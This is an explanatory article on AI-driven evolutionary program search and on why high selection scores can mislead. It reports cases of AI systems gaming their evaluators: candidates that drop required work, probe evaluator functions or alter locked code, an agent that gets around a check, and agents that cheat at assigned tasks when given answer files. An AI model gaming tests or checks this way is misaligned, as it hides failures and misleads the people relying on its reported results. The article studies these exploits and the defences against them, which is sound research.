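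Expert advice had a large effect. In one experiment, AlphaEvolve had to find a small Nikodym set in a grid of *q* × *q* points, where *q* is the square of a prime. Every point of the grid must lie on a line whose other points are all in the set. Without hints, AlphaEvolve's sets left out on the order of *q* log *q* points. Georgiev and colleagues then reran it, adding to the prompt only that a set could leave out about *q*^1.5 points, which is far more when *q* is large. AlphaEvolve immediately did much better and eventually found several sets that left out about that many. The evaluator was the same in both runs, so the difference came from the prompt.

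AlphaEvolve did best when small improvements to a program raised the score smoothly, and sometimes did poorly otherwise. Georgiev and colleagues concluded in 2025 that it was good at finding combinations of standard ideas that nobody had had time to try, but probably unsuited to problems that need a deep new insight.

### Uses outside mathematics

Google uses AlphaEvolve on its computer systems, where small savings are worth a lot. Novikov and colleagues reported in May 2025 that an evolved rule for assigning jobs to machines had been recovering an average of 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing resources for over a year. Another evolved program made one matrix operation 23% faster and shortened the training of Google's Gemini models by 1%. These figures imply that the operation took up about a twentieth of the training time.

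By May 2026, according to Novikov and colleagues, Google was regularly using AlphaEvolve in designing its next AI chips and had built one of the circuits it proposed into the silicon. Changes to Spanner, Google's database system, reduced the data written to storage per request by 20%. AlphaEvolve also found better rules for deciding what to keep in fast memory in two days, a task that had previously taken people months.

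Outside Google's infrastructure, an evolved version of a model that corrects DNA sequencing errors led to 30% fewer errors in detecting genetic variants. On a problem in running electricity grids, a neural network found workable solutions in over 88% of cases, up from 14%. The company FM Logistic improved its routes by 10.4%.

These are successes that the developers chose to report. They support the claim that evolved programs work in practice, but the figures don't show how much evolution contributed and how much came from a capable language model and a good evaluator.

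### Agents that rewrite themselves

The candidate program can also be the one that does the editing. A coding agent is a language model together with ordinary code that gives it instructions, tools and a workflow. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) let such agents rewrite that code. The name refers to Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical program that changes itself only after proving the change will help. Such proofs are practically impossible for a real agent, so the Darwin version tests each change on a benchmark instead.

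In each round, the algorithm chooses a parent from an archive, favoring agents that score well and have few children. The parent reads the records of its own attempts at benchmark tasks, proposes a new feature and adds it to a copy of its code. The algorithm then tests the new agent on the benchmark and adds it to the archive if it runs and can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent.

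On SWE-bench, a benchmark of changes to real software projects, the first agent solved 20.0% of tasks, and the best agent after 80 rounds solved 50.0%. The best agent's new features included viewing and editing parts of a file instead of the whole file, and making several attempts and choosing the best. On Polyglot, a benchmark in several programming languages, a separate run raised the score from 14.2% to 30.7%.

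The Polyglot run also shows how selection can inflate a score. The best agent solved 38.0% of the 50 tasks used during the search, but only 30.7% of the full benchmark. The first agent, which had not been selected for its score, solved 14.0% and 14.2%. The improvement from the first agent to the best was therefore nearly a third smaller on the full benchmark than on the search tasks.

Zhang and colleagues ran the search with Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the SWE-bench improvements carried over to other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the score rose from 19.0% for the first agent to 59.5% for the best one. With OpenAI's o3-mini, it rose from 23.0% to 33.0%. The search had therefore found generally useful tools, not just tricks that suited one model. In a side experiment, however, an agent reportedly got around a check instead of fixing the problem the check was meant to detect.

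Two other versions of the system did worse. In one, the first agent made all the modifications, and progress soon slowed. In the other, there was no archive and each new agent replaced the last, so one bad change held back everything that followed. The winning SWE-bench agent had two ancestors that scored below their parents, and a search that kept only improvements would have rejected them.

### Hyperagents

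The Darwin Gödel Machine still relies on a fixed procedure, written by people and designed for coding, that turns an agent's test results into instructions for its next change. An agent that gets better at coding should also get better at carrying out those instructions, but there is no particular reason to expect that getting better at judging research papers would improve its ability to rewrite itself.

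*Hyperagents* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) puts the part that does the task and the part that makes modifications into one editable program, so a change can affect either. The language model's weights and the evaluation stay fixed, as does the method for choosing parents in the main experiments.

This version improved from 8.4% to 26.7% on Polyglot, about as much as the original. It was then run for 100 rounds on two other tasks together: predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper, and writing a reward function, the score that guides a simulated four-legged robot as it learns to move. The table gives median scores over five runs on test tasks kept out of the search.

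| System | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| First agent | 0.0 | 0.060 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, unchanged | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine, adapted by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |
| Hyperagents, modifying part fixed | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents, no archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |

The zeros for paper decisions make the improvement look larger than it was. The first agent scored 0.0 because its answers weren't in the required format, while random guesses in the right format would have scored about 0.5. Part of the improvement therefore came from finding the right format. A fairer baseline is an existing reviewing agent written by people, which scored 0.630. The hyperagents' lead over the hand-adapted Darwin Gödel Machine is not statistically significant for either task, though they needed no hand adaptation.

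Some of the acquired skill seems to be skill at improving agents. The modifying parts added records of past performance and a memory for lessons from earlier versions. Zhang and colleagues transferred evolved hyperagents to a new task, grading solutions to Olympiad mathematics problems, and held the modifying part fixed. According to The Decoder's *Meta's hyperagents improve at tasks and improve at improving*, which covers the first version of the study, the best new grader gained 0.630 in 50 rounds. Runs that started from the original agent had a median gain of 0.0. Here too the first agent failed on format, so the result shows that the evolved modifier could get past an obstacle that usually stopped the original one. It is weaker evidence of how much better the evolved modifier is at improving an agent that already works.

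Zhang and colleagues say their results don't establish self-accelerating improvement. In early experiments, hyperagents could also change how parents were chosen. The rules they found beat random choice but, according to The Decoder, did not perform as well as the hand-designed rule.

### How much does the evolution contribute?

A language model can write good programs without an evolutionary loop. Researchers can measure what the loop adds by comparing its best program with the best of many that the same model writes independently.

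In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) compared two simple methods with code evolution on nine of AlphaEvolve's mathematical problems, with a budget of $20 per problem for each method. AlphaEvolve's code isn't public, so they used ShinkaEvolve, a similar open-source system. The first method, independent sampling, matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on four problems. The second works in rounds and shows the model some earlier programs that ran, chosen at random regardless of score. It matched or beat ShinkaEvolve on six.

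ShinkaEvolve ran only once per problem, so luck may have decided some of these comparisons. None of the three methods came near AlphaEvolve's result in 11 dimensions, where it arranged 593 equal spheres so that they all touch a central one without overlapping. The simple methods reached 438 and ShinkaEvolve 402. AlphaEvolve probably had a much larger budget and more expert knowledge in its prompts, so this gap doesn't show what evolution contributed either.

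Two studies from IBM Research used many more runs. In *Evolution or Illusion?*, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026) tested three evolutionary methods (OpenEvolve, EvoX and AdaEvolve) on five tasks, running each method 40 times per task with 200 proposed programs per run. Studies in this field usually report one run or a few, but the ranking of the methods depended on the number of runs. On Cloudcast, a task about sending data to many places at low cost, EvoX ranked last when judged by a typical single run and first when judged by the best of 40.

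More runs also exposed a flaw in an evaluator. In another task, a program had to schedule 300 database transactions, in three workloads of 100, to finish as early as possible. The score was 1,000,000/(1 + *T*), where *T* is the total time. The best program that scheduled everything had a *T* of 227 and scored 4,386. AdaEvolve's best program had a *T* of 46 and scored 21,277, because it scheduled one transaction from each workload and left out the other 297. The evaluator checked that the schedule was a valid ordering of the transactions in it, but not that it included every transaction.

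In October 2026, Oved, Pony and colleagues reanalysed these 600 runs in *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens*. Tokens, the word fragments that a model reads and writes, are a reasonable measure of its computation. Each proposal in an evolutionary run used between 16,000 and 39,000 tokens, because the prompt included earlier programs. An independent sample needed only the task description and used 4,000 to 6,000. Comparing equal numbers of programs therefore gave evolution about six times as many tokens.

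With equal tokens, and after removing programs that exploited the evaluators, evolution beat independent sampling by 23% to 28% in three of the 15 combinations of method and task. Its advantage was 5% or less in another 11, and sampling was slightly ahead in the remaining one. Before these programs were removed, the largest advantage was AdaEvolve's on transaction scheduling, where it scored 5.06 times as much as sampling. The ratio fell to 1.02 after removing a program that scheduled only 3 of the 300 transactions.

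Once this exploit appeared, evolution spread it. In the worst run, the 69 highest-scoring distinct programs all used it. Only 3 of the 120 runs on this task ended with such a program as their best, but one of these programs won overall because the winner was the best from many runs.

The table shows evolution's score divided by the score from sampling with the same number of tokens. Each range covers the three methods, and a dash means that Oved and colleagues did not run that combination.

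| Task | GPT-5 mini | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heilbronn triangle problem | 1.23–1.28 | 1.17–1.26 | – |
| Circle packing | 1.01–1.04 | 1.01–1.07 | – |
| Cloudcast | 0.99–1.05 | – | 1.53–1.59 |
| Transaction scheduling | 1.02–1.04 | – | 1.15–1.25 |
| PRISM (serving language models) | 1.00 | – | 1.06–1.15 |

The main result, from GPT-5 mini, doesn't hold for every model. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, evolution was ahead on all three tasks tested, by 30% on average. With the transaction exploits excluded, switching from equal programs to equal tokens lowered GPT-5 mini's average ratio only from 1.09 to 1.07, despite the sixfold difference in token use. The switch gave sampling far more attempts, but most of them added little.

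Oved and colleagues point out that their comparison favours sampling. The comparison stopped when their pool of 8,000 samples per task ran out, at about a fifth of the tokens the evolutionary runs used. By then sampling had nearly stopped improving, with the last doubling of its budget adding between 0% and 3.6%, while evolution was still getting better. Evolution's measured advantages are therefore lower bounds on what longer runs would show.

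The choice between editing a good program and drawing a fresh sample can depend on the length of the search. Suppose a fresh sample beats the current record with probability *p*, and an edit does so with probability *q*. If an edit uses six times as many tokens, it is the better use of tokens only when *q* is more than 6*p*. At first the record is low and fresh samples often beat it. As the record rises, *p* can fall almost to zero, while *q* stays higher if good programs still have room for small improvements. This seems to happen in the Heilbronn problem, where the goal is to place points in a triangle so that no three of them form a very small triangle. Oved and colleagues found that editing a good program kept producing improvements there, while on the other tasks a fresh sample from GPT-5 mini was almost as good.

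The design of the loop can matter too. *CodeEvolve* (2025) tested an open-source system on packing circles into a square. With 32 circles, only the full version of the system beat AlphaEvolve's result. With 26, a simpler evolutionary loop needed more than twice as many evaluations to match the full version. These tests counted evaluations, not tokens, so they may understate the computation needed for the more elaborate prompts.

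There is less evidence about self-rewriting agents. The Darwin Gödel Machine experiments compare versions of the loop with each other, but not with independently written agents at equal cost. Gideoni and colleagues made that comparison for systems that combine several calls to a language model to solve competition mathematics problems. Evolved designs and independently sampled ones performed about equally well, and both did worse on new problems than taking a majority vote over several answers. The search tested each design only three times, so the winners were partly lucky.

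The formulation of a problem could matter more than the search method. On one of the nine mathematical problems, an uncertainty inequality, AlphaEvolve and the other three methods had lowered the best known bound from 0.3523 to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that it covered more functions and was easier to optimise. With the same $20 budget, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods reached 0.3482, an improvement about 20 times as large as the earlier one.

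## What does a high score prove?

A search ends with its highest-scoring candidate, but that score can overstate how good the candidate is for three reasons. The candidate may have been lucky, the selector may only approximate what its builders want, or the candidate may be an exploit, which scores well through a flaw in the selector. These problems call for different remedies. For example, repeating a noisy test shows whether a score was lucky, but a flawed selector can give the same wrong score every time.

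### Luck

Suppose 100 equally good candidates, each of which would get half of all possible questions right, take a test of 100 questions. The expected score is 50, with a standard deviation of √(100 · 0.5 · 0.5) = 5. The highest of 100 draws from a bell curve is on average about 2.5 standard deviations above the mean, so the winner scores about 62. On a new test, the winner would score about 50, like all the others.

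This bias, known as the winner's curse, grows slowly with the number of candidates. The best of 4 candidates scores about 5 points too high, and the best of 16 about 9. The bias is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, so on a test of 10,000 questions the best of 100 candidates would score about 1.3 points too high.

Real candidates usually differ in quality. If their true levels have a standard deviation of *s*, the test adds an error with a standard deviation of *e*, and both follow bell curves, then the share of the winner's lead over the average that is real is

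*s*² / (*s*² + *e*²)

With *s* = 2 and *e* = 5, the share is 14%. The best of 100 candidates leads the average by 13.5 points on the test but by only 1.9 in reality. Lengthening the test from 100 questions to 1,600 reduces *e* to 1.25. The winner's measured lead then falls to 5.9 points, but its real lead rises to 4.3.

Even noisy selection helps on average if the typical candidate is no worse than what it would replace, but in systems that rewrite their own instructions, the typical candidate usually is worse. In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) had Qwen language models rewrite the instruction they followed when sorting questions by type or solving school mathematics problems. Each round produced four rewrites, and the loop kept the best one if it beat the current instruction. In some runs, Hu and Tang scored every rewrite on 600 questions that the loop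 never used. The first rewrite often helped, but after that only 4% to 39% of rewrites were real improvements, depending on the model and task.

When test scores are noisy, a rule that keeps whatever scores better will accept some harmful changes. If a rewrite is really 5 points worse and the measured difference has a standard error of 5 points, the rewrite will still score better 16% of the time. In those cases, the loop records an average gain of 2.6 points, although true performance fell by 5.

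In their main study, which they registered in advance, the loop reused the same test questions in every round. The final score exceeded the accuracy on unused questions by 13 to 20 points with 16 test questions, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. With 16 questions, the scores reported by two established prompt optimisers also overstated the gain, by up to 26 points for GEPA and up to 7 for MIPROv2.

The stricter rules for accepting a change that Hu and Tang tested did not beat the simple rule over whole runs. One possible reason is that the current instruction owes part of its score to luck on the questions used to test it, so a challenger already has to beat an inflated score. The data are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. Using more test questions improved the real result on sorting questions but not on mathematics. The bias in reported scores is easier to fix. Scoring the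 first and last instructions on 64 unused questions removed it on average, although a single estimate could still be off by about 6 points.

### The Resolution Hypothesis

Much of the recent work on self-improving agents may have this problem. These systems keep the language model's weights fixed and evolve the text or code around it, such as prompts, stored lessons and written instructions called skills. *The Resolution Hypothesis* (Zeng, Lan and colleagues, November 2026) argues that the models do propose good changes, but the agents stall because the tests are too noisy to identify them. The study covers seven methods, six models and more than 10 million model calls.

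To isolate the selection step, they collected 100 skills and ran an agent with each one many times on 11 tasks from Terminal-Bench, a benchmark of work done by typing commands. The selectors used only the first attempt or two at each task, and the remaining attempts were used to estimate how good each skill really was. Given two skills, a selector that used one attempt picked the better one 49.7% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing. The selection rules of GEPA and of another method, SkillOpt-Lite, picked it 48.6% of the time with two attempts. Language models that read the full record of an attempt did no better, at 45% to 49%.

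These errors add up over a whole run. Zeng and colleagues retested every intermediate version from 16 runs of the same two methods, eight times per task. The scores recorded during the runs had risen by 6.9 to 9.0 points. In the new tests, the change ranged from a loss of 3.2 points to a gain of 0.4.

The best score in a second set of 100 skills is weak evidence that good proposals exist. That skill had a success rate of 57.5%, compared with an average of 49.2%, but each rate came from only 160 attempts, so luck alone could put the best of 100 equal skills up to about 10 points ahead. A comparison with a simulated set, in which all the skills were equally good, gives better evidence. Picking the best skill for each task gave a result 3.3 to 3.4 points higher in the real set than in the simulated one. So the skills do differ, but by too little to detect with one attempt per task.

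Comparisons between whole methods have the same weakness. Across nine papers, the median lead of a new method over its strongest rival was 3.4 points, and the leads usually came from a single run. Reliably detecting a lead of that size on Terminal-Bench would take about 23 runs per method. With one run each, the best of four methods gets the highest score 33% of the time, while a random guess would pick it 25% of the time.

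Some published gains, at 10 to 40 points, are far too large to be luck. To find the cause, Zeng and colleagues added a single sentence to the original, unevolved instructions. Across 27 pairs of model and benchmark, that sentence recovered a median of 90% of the reported gain. It typically exploited the grading, for instance by telling the agent to use the only answer format the grader accepted. When they repaired the graders and rescored the evolved versions, the median gain fell from 17.6 points to 0.8. A noisy selector can reliably pick out only large effects, and on these benchmarks the large effects came mostly from flaws in the grading.

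The evidence about individual candidates comes from one benchmark, and the study did not test program search of the AlphaEvolve kind. In program search, an evaluator often gives the same program the same score every time, as when it counts the lists in a cap set, so no candidate can be lucky in this way. Luck does affect the score when a few test cases stand in for many, which may partly explain why the Darwin Gödel Machine's best agent did worse on the full benchmark than on its search tasks. It also affects scores that depend on timing or simulated randomness, for which *Let the Barbarians In* (Cheng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) recommends using the median of several evaluations.

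Zeng and colleagues suggest supplementing pass-or-fail results with checks on what the agent does along the way, such as whether it leaves error messages visible when it tests its work. In a preliminary analysis, the rates on those checks had 13 to 57 times less noise. But an agent that passes more of them doesn't necessarily solve more tasks, so relying on them would make selection depend less on luck but reward something other than solving tasks.

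### A selector that approximates the aim

The best-studied selector of this kind is the reward model. People cannot grade the millions of answers that a language model produces in training, so developers train a second network to predict how people would judge them. People compare pairs of answers to the same question, and the network gives each answer a score *r*. The probability that a person prefers the first answer is modelled as σ(*r*₁ − *r*₂), where the logistic function σ converts the difference in scores to a probability. Training adjusts the network's scores to make the choices people made more likely under this model.

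Developers can then use the trained reward model as a selector in two ways. In best-of-*n*, the language model writes *n* answers and the program keeps the one with the highest score. In reinforcement learning, the reward model's score is the reward used to train the language model.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured how true quality changes as selection gets stronger. Using human judges throughout would have been impractical, so they used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion weights instead. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion weights, on pairs of answers labelled by the gold model. They then optimised a language model against each smaller model (the proxy) and tracked the scores the gold model gave its answers.

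They measured the strength of the optimisation by how far the language model's answers had moved from the original distribution. The distance *d* is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two. For best-of-*n*, that divergence is log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*, so *d* is about 1.4 for the best of 16 and 2.4 for the best of 1,000. The change in the gold score closely followed these formulas:

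- Best-of-*n*: *R*(*d*) = *d* · (α − β*d*)
- Reinforcement learning: *R*(*d*) = *d* · (α − β log *d*)

The constants α and β depend on the method and the proxy. In the first formula, α is the initial rate of improvement and β controls how soon the proxy's errors cancel it. Quality peaks at *d* = α/(2β) for best-of-*n* and at *d* = *e*^(α/β − 1) for reinforcement learning, and then declines.

With α = 1 and β = 0.2, for example, best-of-*n* peaks at *d* = 2.5, or about 1,400 answers. The gain would fall back to zero at *d* = 5, which would take about 200 billion answers. Best-of-*n* therefore tends to show only the start of the decline, whereas reinforcement learning can move a model much further. The proxy's score generally keeps rising past the peak, so a developer who watches only that score cannot tell when to stop.

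Larger proxies and more comparisons raised the peak gold score. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies learned almost nothing. Penalising the language model for moving away from its original behaviour did not improve the gold score at a given distance from that behaviour, and in these experiments it had much the same effect as stopping early. The curves compare the proxies only with the gold model, so they leave out any further gap between the gold model and people.

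Quality falls only if some bad answers score very well. Ordinary error in the proxy isn't enough. If the error were unrelated to quality and both followed bell curves, the formula for luck would apply, and stronger selection would still find better answers, only more slowly. But suppose one answer in 1,000 is bad and has an odd feature that the proxy rates above everything else. A sample of 16 includes such an answer only 1.6% of the time, so selection is nearly always between ordinary answers, and quality improves. A sample of 1,000 includes one 63% of the time, and a sample of 5,000 over 99% of the time. Strong selection therefore usually picks a bad answer, even though the proxy is accurate on 99.9% of answers.

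Such effects still occur in commercial training. *CHEATBENCH* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic rolled back a training run after problems that included agents learning to satisfy a reward for honesty by adding too many disclaimers. Disclaimers may well indicate honesty in ordinary answers, but they no longer do once training rewards them.

One response is to keep correcting the approximation with real results, as *Janus* does with its evolving stand-in evaluators. On a battery problem, the evolved evaluator added terms for peak temperature and chemical ageing, which brought it closer to the limits the full simulation enforces. Without evaluator evolution, results on two other design problems fell by 5% to 34%.

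### Exploits

Evolutionary methods produced exploits long before language models were involved. Lehman, Clune and colleagues (2018), in *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution*, collected first-hand accounts from researchers, including these three:

- In 1994 Karl Sims tried to evolve simulated creatures that could walk, and scored them by their average speed over ten seconds. Evolution produced tall, rigid creatures that fell over, some of them turning somersaults to keep going.
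- A system for repairing programs scored each candidate by how closely its output matched the correct output, which was stored in files. One candidate deleted the files. With nothing left to compare, the test gave a perfect score to that candidate and to all the others.
- In 1997 Robert Feldt evolved a controller for the brakes that stop aircraft landing on a carrier. Almost at once, it reached nearly perfect scores by applying a force so large that the number overflowed and the simulator recorded it as zero.

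Gradient training can also produce networks that exploit the loss. CycleGAN is a GAN that converts one kind of image into another, such as aerial photographs into maps. One generator turns the photograph into a map, a second turns the map back into a photograph, and the loss penalises any difference between the original and restored photographs. This is meant to make the map match the place in the photograph. But an ordinary map leaves out most of what a photograph contains, so it isn't enough to restore the photograph exactly. *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography* (2017) shows that the first generator hides the missing information in the map as a fine-grained pattern that people can hardly see. A good restoration therefore doesn't prove that the visible map is accurate.

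Georgiev and colleagues describe a "cheating phenomenon" in AlphaEvolve, a program-search system. It exploited conditions that the evaluator checked only at certain points, as well as unreliable answers from small language models used in some problems. In *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of people working with AlphaEvolve, one user described a program that defined its own kind of list and changed what "length" meant.

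Many large language models contain sub-networks called experts, and each piece of text uses only a few of them. A load balancer decides how many copies of each expert to run and on which processors. Cheng and colleagues evolved a load balancer, scoring candidates on speed and on how evenly they spread the work. One candidate achieved an even spread by giving 97% of the experts zero weight.

The other case concerns the cache in which a language model stores intermediate results for everything it has read. This cache can take up more memory than the model. *Discovering KV Cache Eviction Policies via LLM-Guided Program Evolution* (Poudel, Wu and colleagues, 2026) evolved rules for choosing which entries to keep. One edit removed the step that cut the list of entries to the permitted length. The resulting rule kept the entire cache, and the evaluator, which did not check the length, gave it a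 high score for compression without loss.

*The Time is Here for Just-in-Time Systems* (2026) sorts nine exploits from evolved data-storage programs into four kinds. Some candidates satisfied the specification but broke a rule nobody had written down, as the load balancer and the cache policy did. Others relied on a quirk of the test data, interfered with the measuring software, or got information from outside the area they were supposed to run in. The first two kinds were the most common. Both can happen even when the candidate doesn't tamper with the evaluator, so protecting the evaluator's code is not enough to prevent them.

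### Why selection spreads an exploit

A lucky candidate does limited damage if each generation faces new tests, because its descendants don't inherit its luck. An exploit can do more damage because descendants do inherit it. If the exploit scores higher than any legitimate solution, the candidates that inherit it soon supply most of the parents, and the search improves the exploit instead of legitimate solutions. The program that scheduled 3 of 300 transactions spread through its run this way.

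Even a very rare exploit can take over, because the search has to find it only once. In systems like AlphaEvolve, the prompt also includes high-scoring programs as examples, so the language model learns from the exploit how to get a high score. The deleted files instead gave every candidate the same perfect score, so selection could no longer favor better candidates.

A language model can also look for an exploit deliberately, which random mutation cannot. Phan and colleagues gave nine AI agents difficult assignments that implied they should work honestly, and in most of them left clues to a way of cheating, such as a file containing the answers. Overall cheating rates ranged from 11% for Claude Opus 5.5 to 78% for Grok 4.7. On matched tasks, some older models cheated less than newer ones, even when they found the opportunity. But a recent model had the lowest overall rate, so greater ability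 need not mean more cheating. These tests involved no evolutionary loop, where even a low rate may be enough for cheating to spread, since selection would favour the few candidates that cheat.

### Making exploits harder

One defence is to limit which code the generator may change. In one of Cheng and colleagues' tasks, a program had to place language models on processors with limited memory. When the generator could rewrite the whole file, it deleted the variable that held the memory limit. The program then caught the resulting error and carried on without a limit. In a task about copying data between regions at low cost, a rewritten file left out some of the data and cut the cost by 90%. If the generator can edit only a marked section, the rest of the code stays the same. Cheng and colleagues report that whole-file rewrites made exploits more frequent and harder to notice, but give no rates.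 The restriction also has to be enforced. In one of Poudel and colleagues' runs, a candidate altered code that was supposed to be locked.

Restricting edits would not have prevented the load balancer and cache policy exploits, because both used code that the generator was allowed to write. Preventing them required checks on the output. Cheng and colleagues added a rule that every expert must have at least one copy. Poudel and colleagues now check that the chosen cache entries are valid, that none appears twice, and that the number of entries fits the selection rule. A candidate that fails gets no quality score, however accurate the model is with its cache.

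*SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark in which agents write fast code for graphics processors, provides evidence on a larger scale. It checks the code as it runs and also uses a language model to read it. Together these checks rejected 589 submissions, 14.5% of the total.

| Exploit | Submissions | Share of all submissions |
|---|---|---|
| Calculating with less precise numbers than required | 259 | 6.4% |
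| Replacing the functions that measure time | 134 | 3.3% |
| Moving work to where the timer doesn't record it | 100 | 2.5% |
| Saving correct answers and replaying them during timing | 67 | 1.6% |

The remaining rejections involved rarer tricks. These figures show that the checks caught a good deal, but not how much they missed.

A second agent can inspect each candidate and judge whether it solves the problem or exploits the evaluator. *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents* (Ishibashi, Yano and Oyamada, 2026) tested this on packing 26 circles into a unit square, where the score is the sum of the radii. With the stronger of two OpenAI models as the generator, the inspector flagged 8% of candidates in one setup and 17% in another. With the weaker model, it flagged none. This is some evidence that more capable models produce more exploits, but it comes from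 only two models and two runs per setup.

The paper concludes that inspection improved the search with the stronger model, but its best scores don't support this. In one setup, the best valid packing scored 2.636 with or without the inspector. In the other, it scored 2.631 with the inspector and 2.636 without. Inspection also used part of a fixed budget, so the search produced about a quarter fewer candidates.

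Without an inspector, the highest recorded scores were above 10 billion. Ishibashi and colleagues discarded every score above 3. This cut-off is safe because the circles cannot cover more area than the square, which limits the sum of the 26 radii to √(26/π), or about 2.88. Discarding scores above a proven limit never removes a real discovery, but it doesn't remove exploits that score below the limit.

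Most problems have no such limit. *Initialization Improves LLM-Driven Discovery* (2026) describes candidates that searched the running program for the evaluator's functions and used them to test several answers before submitting the best. Genuine solutions had never scored much above 0.01, so the researchers discarded everything above 0.015, a rule that would also discard a genuine breakthrough.

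The evaluator can also be inspected before the search begins. The version of AlphaEvolve described in *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* includes an agent that reviews the user's evaluator for loopholes seen in earlier projects. The agent was good at finding common loopholes, but new exploits still often appeared during the search.

Telling a model not to cheat is less reliable. Phan and colleagues added to their prompts either "Don't cheat!" or a request for the agent's own work. These additions could reduce cheating substantially but did not reliably prevent it, and one model cheated more often when asked for its own work.

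### When a score can be trusted

How much a second test proves depends on what it shares with the first. The table shows which problems each kind of test can expose.

| Why the score is too high | Same cases, run again | New cases, same scoring rule | New cases, separate measure of the aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Luck from randomness in each run | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Luck in the choice of test cases | No | Yes | Yes |
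| Scoring rule only approximates the aim | No | No | Yes |
| Exploit of a quirk in the test data | No | Yes, if the new data lack the quirk | Yes, if the new data lack the quirk |
| Exploit of the scoring rule or its software | No | Usually not | Usually |

New cases help only if nobody uses them for selection. If a developer tries 100 candidates on the new cases and reports the best result, the winner's curse inflates that result again.

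The new test must also be large enough to detect the difference in question. If two candidates each answer about half of 400 new questions correctly, and their mistakes are unrelated, the difference between their scores has a standard error of 3.5 percentage points. A 3-point lead is therefore weak evidence that one candidate is better. A 15-point lead is almost certainly not luck, but it could still come from exploiting the grader. Zeng and colleagues' results suggest that an unusually large gain is a reason to inspect the grader.

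Scores are most reliable when they measure exactly what people want. For example, a short program can count the lists in FunSearch's cap set of 512 and check that no three of them break the rule, and mathematicians wanted to increase the size of a valid collection. Luck may affect whether the search finds such a collection, but not whether the collection is valid. Nobody can write a program like that to measure a chatbot's helpfulness, so developers who optimise a reward model need people to keep judging fresh answers during training. They should stop when those judgements no longer improve, even if the reward model's score is still rising.

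## Does selection determine how a system behaves where it was never tested?

Even a score that measures exactly what people want describes a candidate only on the inputs that somebody tested. The argument that selection leaves the rest open has three steps:

1. Selection depends only on a candidate's outputs on the tested inputs.
2. Many different internal mechanisms produce the same outputs on those inputs.
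3. Some of those mechanisms produce different outputs on other inputs.

If all three hold, the tests don't determine which of these mechanisms the search ends up with. Philosophers of science call this underdetermination.

Suppose a program reads ten binary digits and answers yes or no. It is tested on 1,000 of the 1,024 possible inputs and answers all of them correctly. It could answer the other 24 in 2²⁴, or about 16.8 million, different ways and still get a perfect score on the test.

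A selector can look at more than a candidate's outputs. FunSearch is more likely to select shorter programs, and some systems have a second agent read each candidate's code. These checks narrow the range of mechanisms a selected candidate might use, but rarely to only one.

The second step fails if the tests cover every input, or if the candidates come from a narrow enough family. Hillis's sorting networks are such a family. They can only compare and swap, so strings of zeros and ones are enough to test them completely. An ordinary program could instead count the 1s in a string and print that many after the zeros, which would pass all those tests but fail on any list containing a 7.

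As for the third step, mechanisms that work differently inside may behave identically on every input, or differ only on inputs that never come up. If later inputs come from the same source as the tests, good average performance on many tests predicts good average performance in use, whatever the mechanism. So the argument matters mainly for new kinds of input and for rare inputs with serious consequences.

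### Inductive bias

The main reply is that training doesn't pick at random among mechanisms with equal scores. Every method has an inductive bias, a tendency to arrive at some mechanisms rather than others, and the no-free-lunch theorem implies that no method could learn from examples without one. If the correct answer in the ten-digit example is yes whenever the first digit is 1, a method that tries simple rules first will probably find that rule after a few dozen tests and get all the remaining inputs right. The figure of 16.8 million is therefore a poor guide to how likely a failure is.

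This reply is correct, but it means that behaviour on untested inputs depends on both the tests and the bias. Anyone relying on that behaviour needs a reason to think the bias favours the intended mechanism. If the first two digits were equal in every tested input, the rules "yes if the first digit is 1" and "yes if the second digit is 1" would score the same. They are also equally simple, so a bias towards simple rules wouldn't favour either one.

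In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then put it in mazes that contained a yellow gem and a red line. During training, seeking yellow objects and seeking lines would have earned the same reward. In 102 trials with the new objects, the agent went for the yellow gem 89% of the time, so something in the network or the training method favoured colour. If its builders had wanted it to seek lines, they could not have detected this bias from the training scores.

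### Thompson's circuit

Selection may even find a kind of mechanism that its builders did not have in mind. In *An Evolved Circuit, Intrinsic in Silicon, Entwined with Physics*, Thompson (1997) used a genetic algorithm to configure a real chip, a grid of small logic cells whose functions and connections a computer can reset. The chip had to distinguish between tones of about 1 and 10 kilohertz by giving a steady high voltage for one and a steady low voltage for the other.

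This was hard because the circuit had no clock. A cell passes on a signal in under five billionths of a second, while one cycle of the faster tone lasts a ten-thousandth of a second. Many people thought the task impossible with 100 cells and no outside components.

Each candidate was a string of 1,800 bits that configured a 10 by 10 corner of the chip. The computer loaded it, played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order, and scored the difference between the average output voltages for the tones. An earlier scoring rule, which registered only whether the voltage was above or below a threshold, had failed. With a population of 50, the last visible errors disappeared after about 4,100 generations. The full run of 5,000 generations took two to three weeks.

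Thompson then looked for cells that the circuit didn't need by holding their outputs constant and checking whether performance dropped. Only 32 of the 100 cells mattered. Some of those had no wired path to the circuit's output, yet holding one of them constant badly disrupted the circuit. Thompson suggests that these cells influenced their neighbours through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling.

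A logic diagram of the circuit would leave such effects out. Neither a simulation nor a copy built from separate small chips could do the task. In later measurements, the circuit appeared inactive during each high pulse of the input, yet it still responded to the pulse's length, and nobody could fully explain how.

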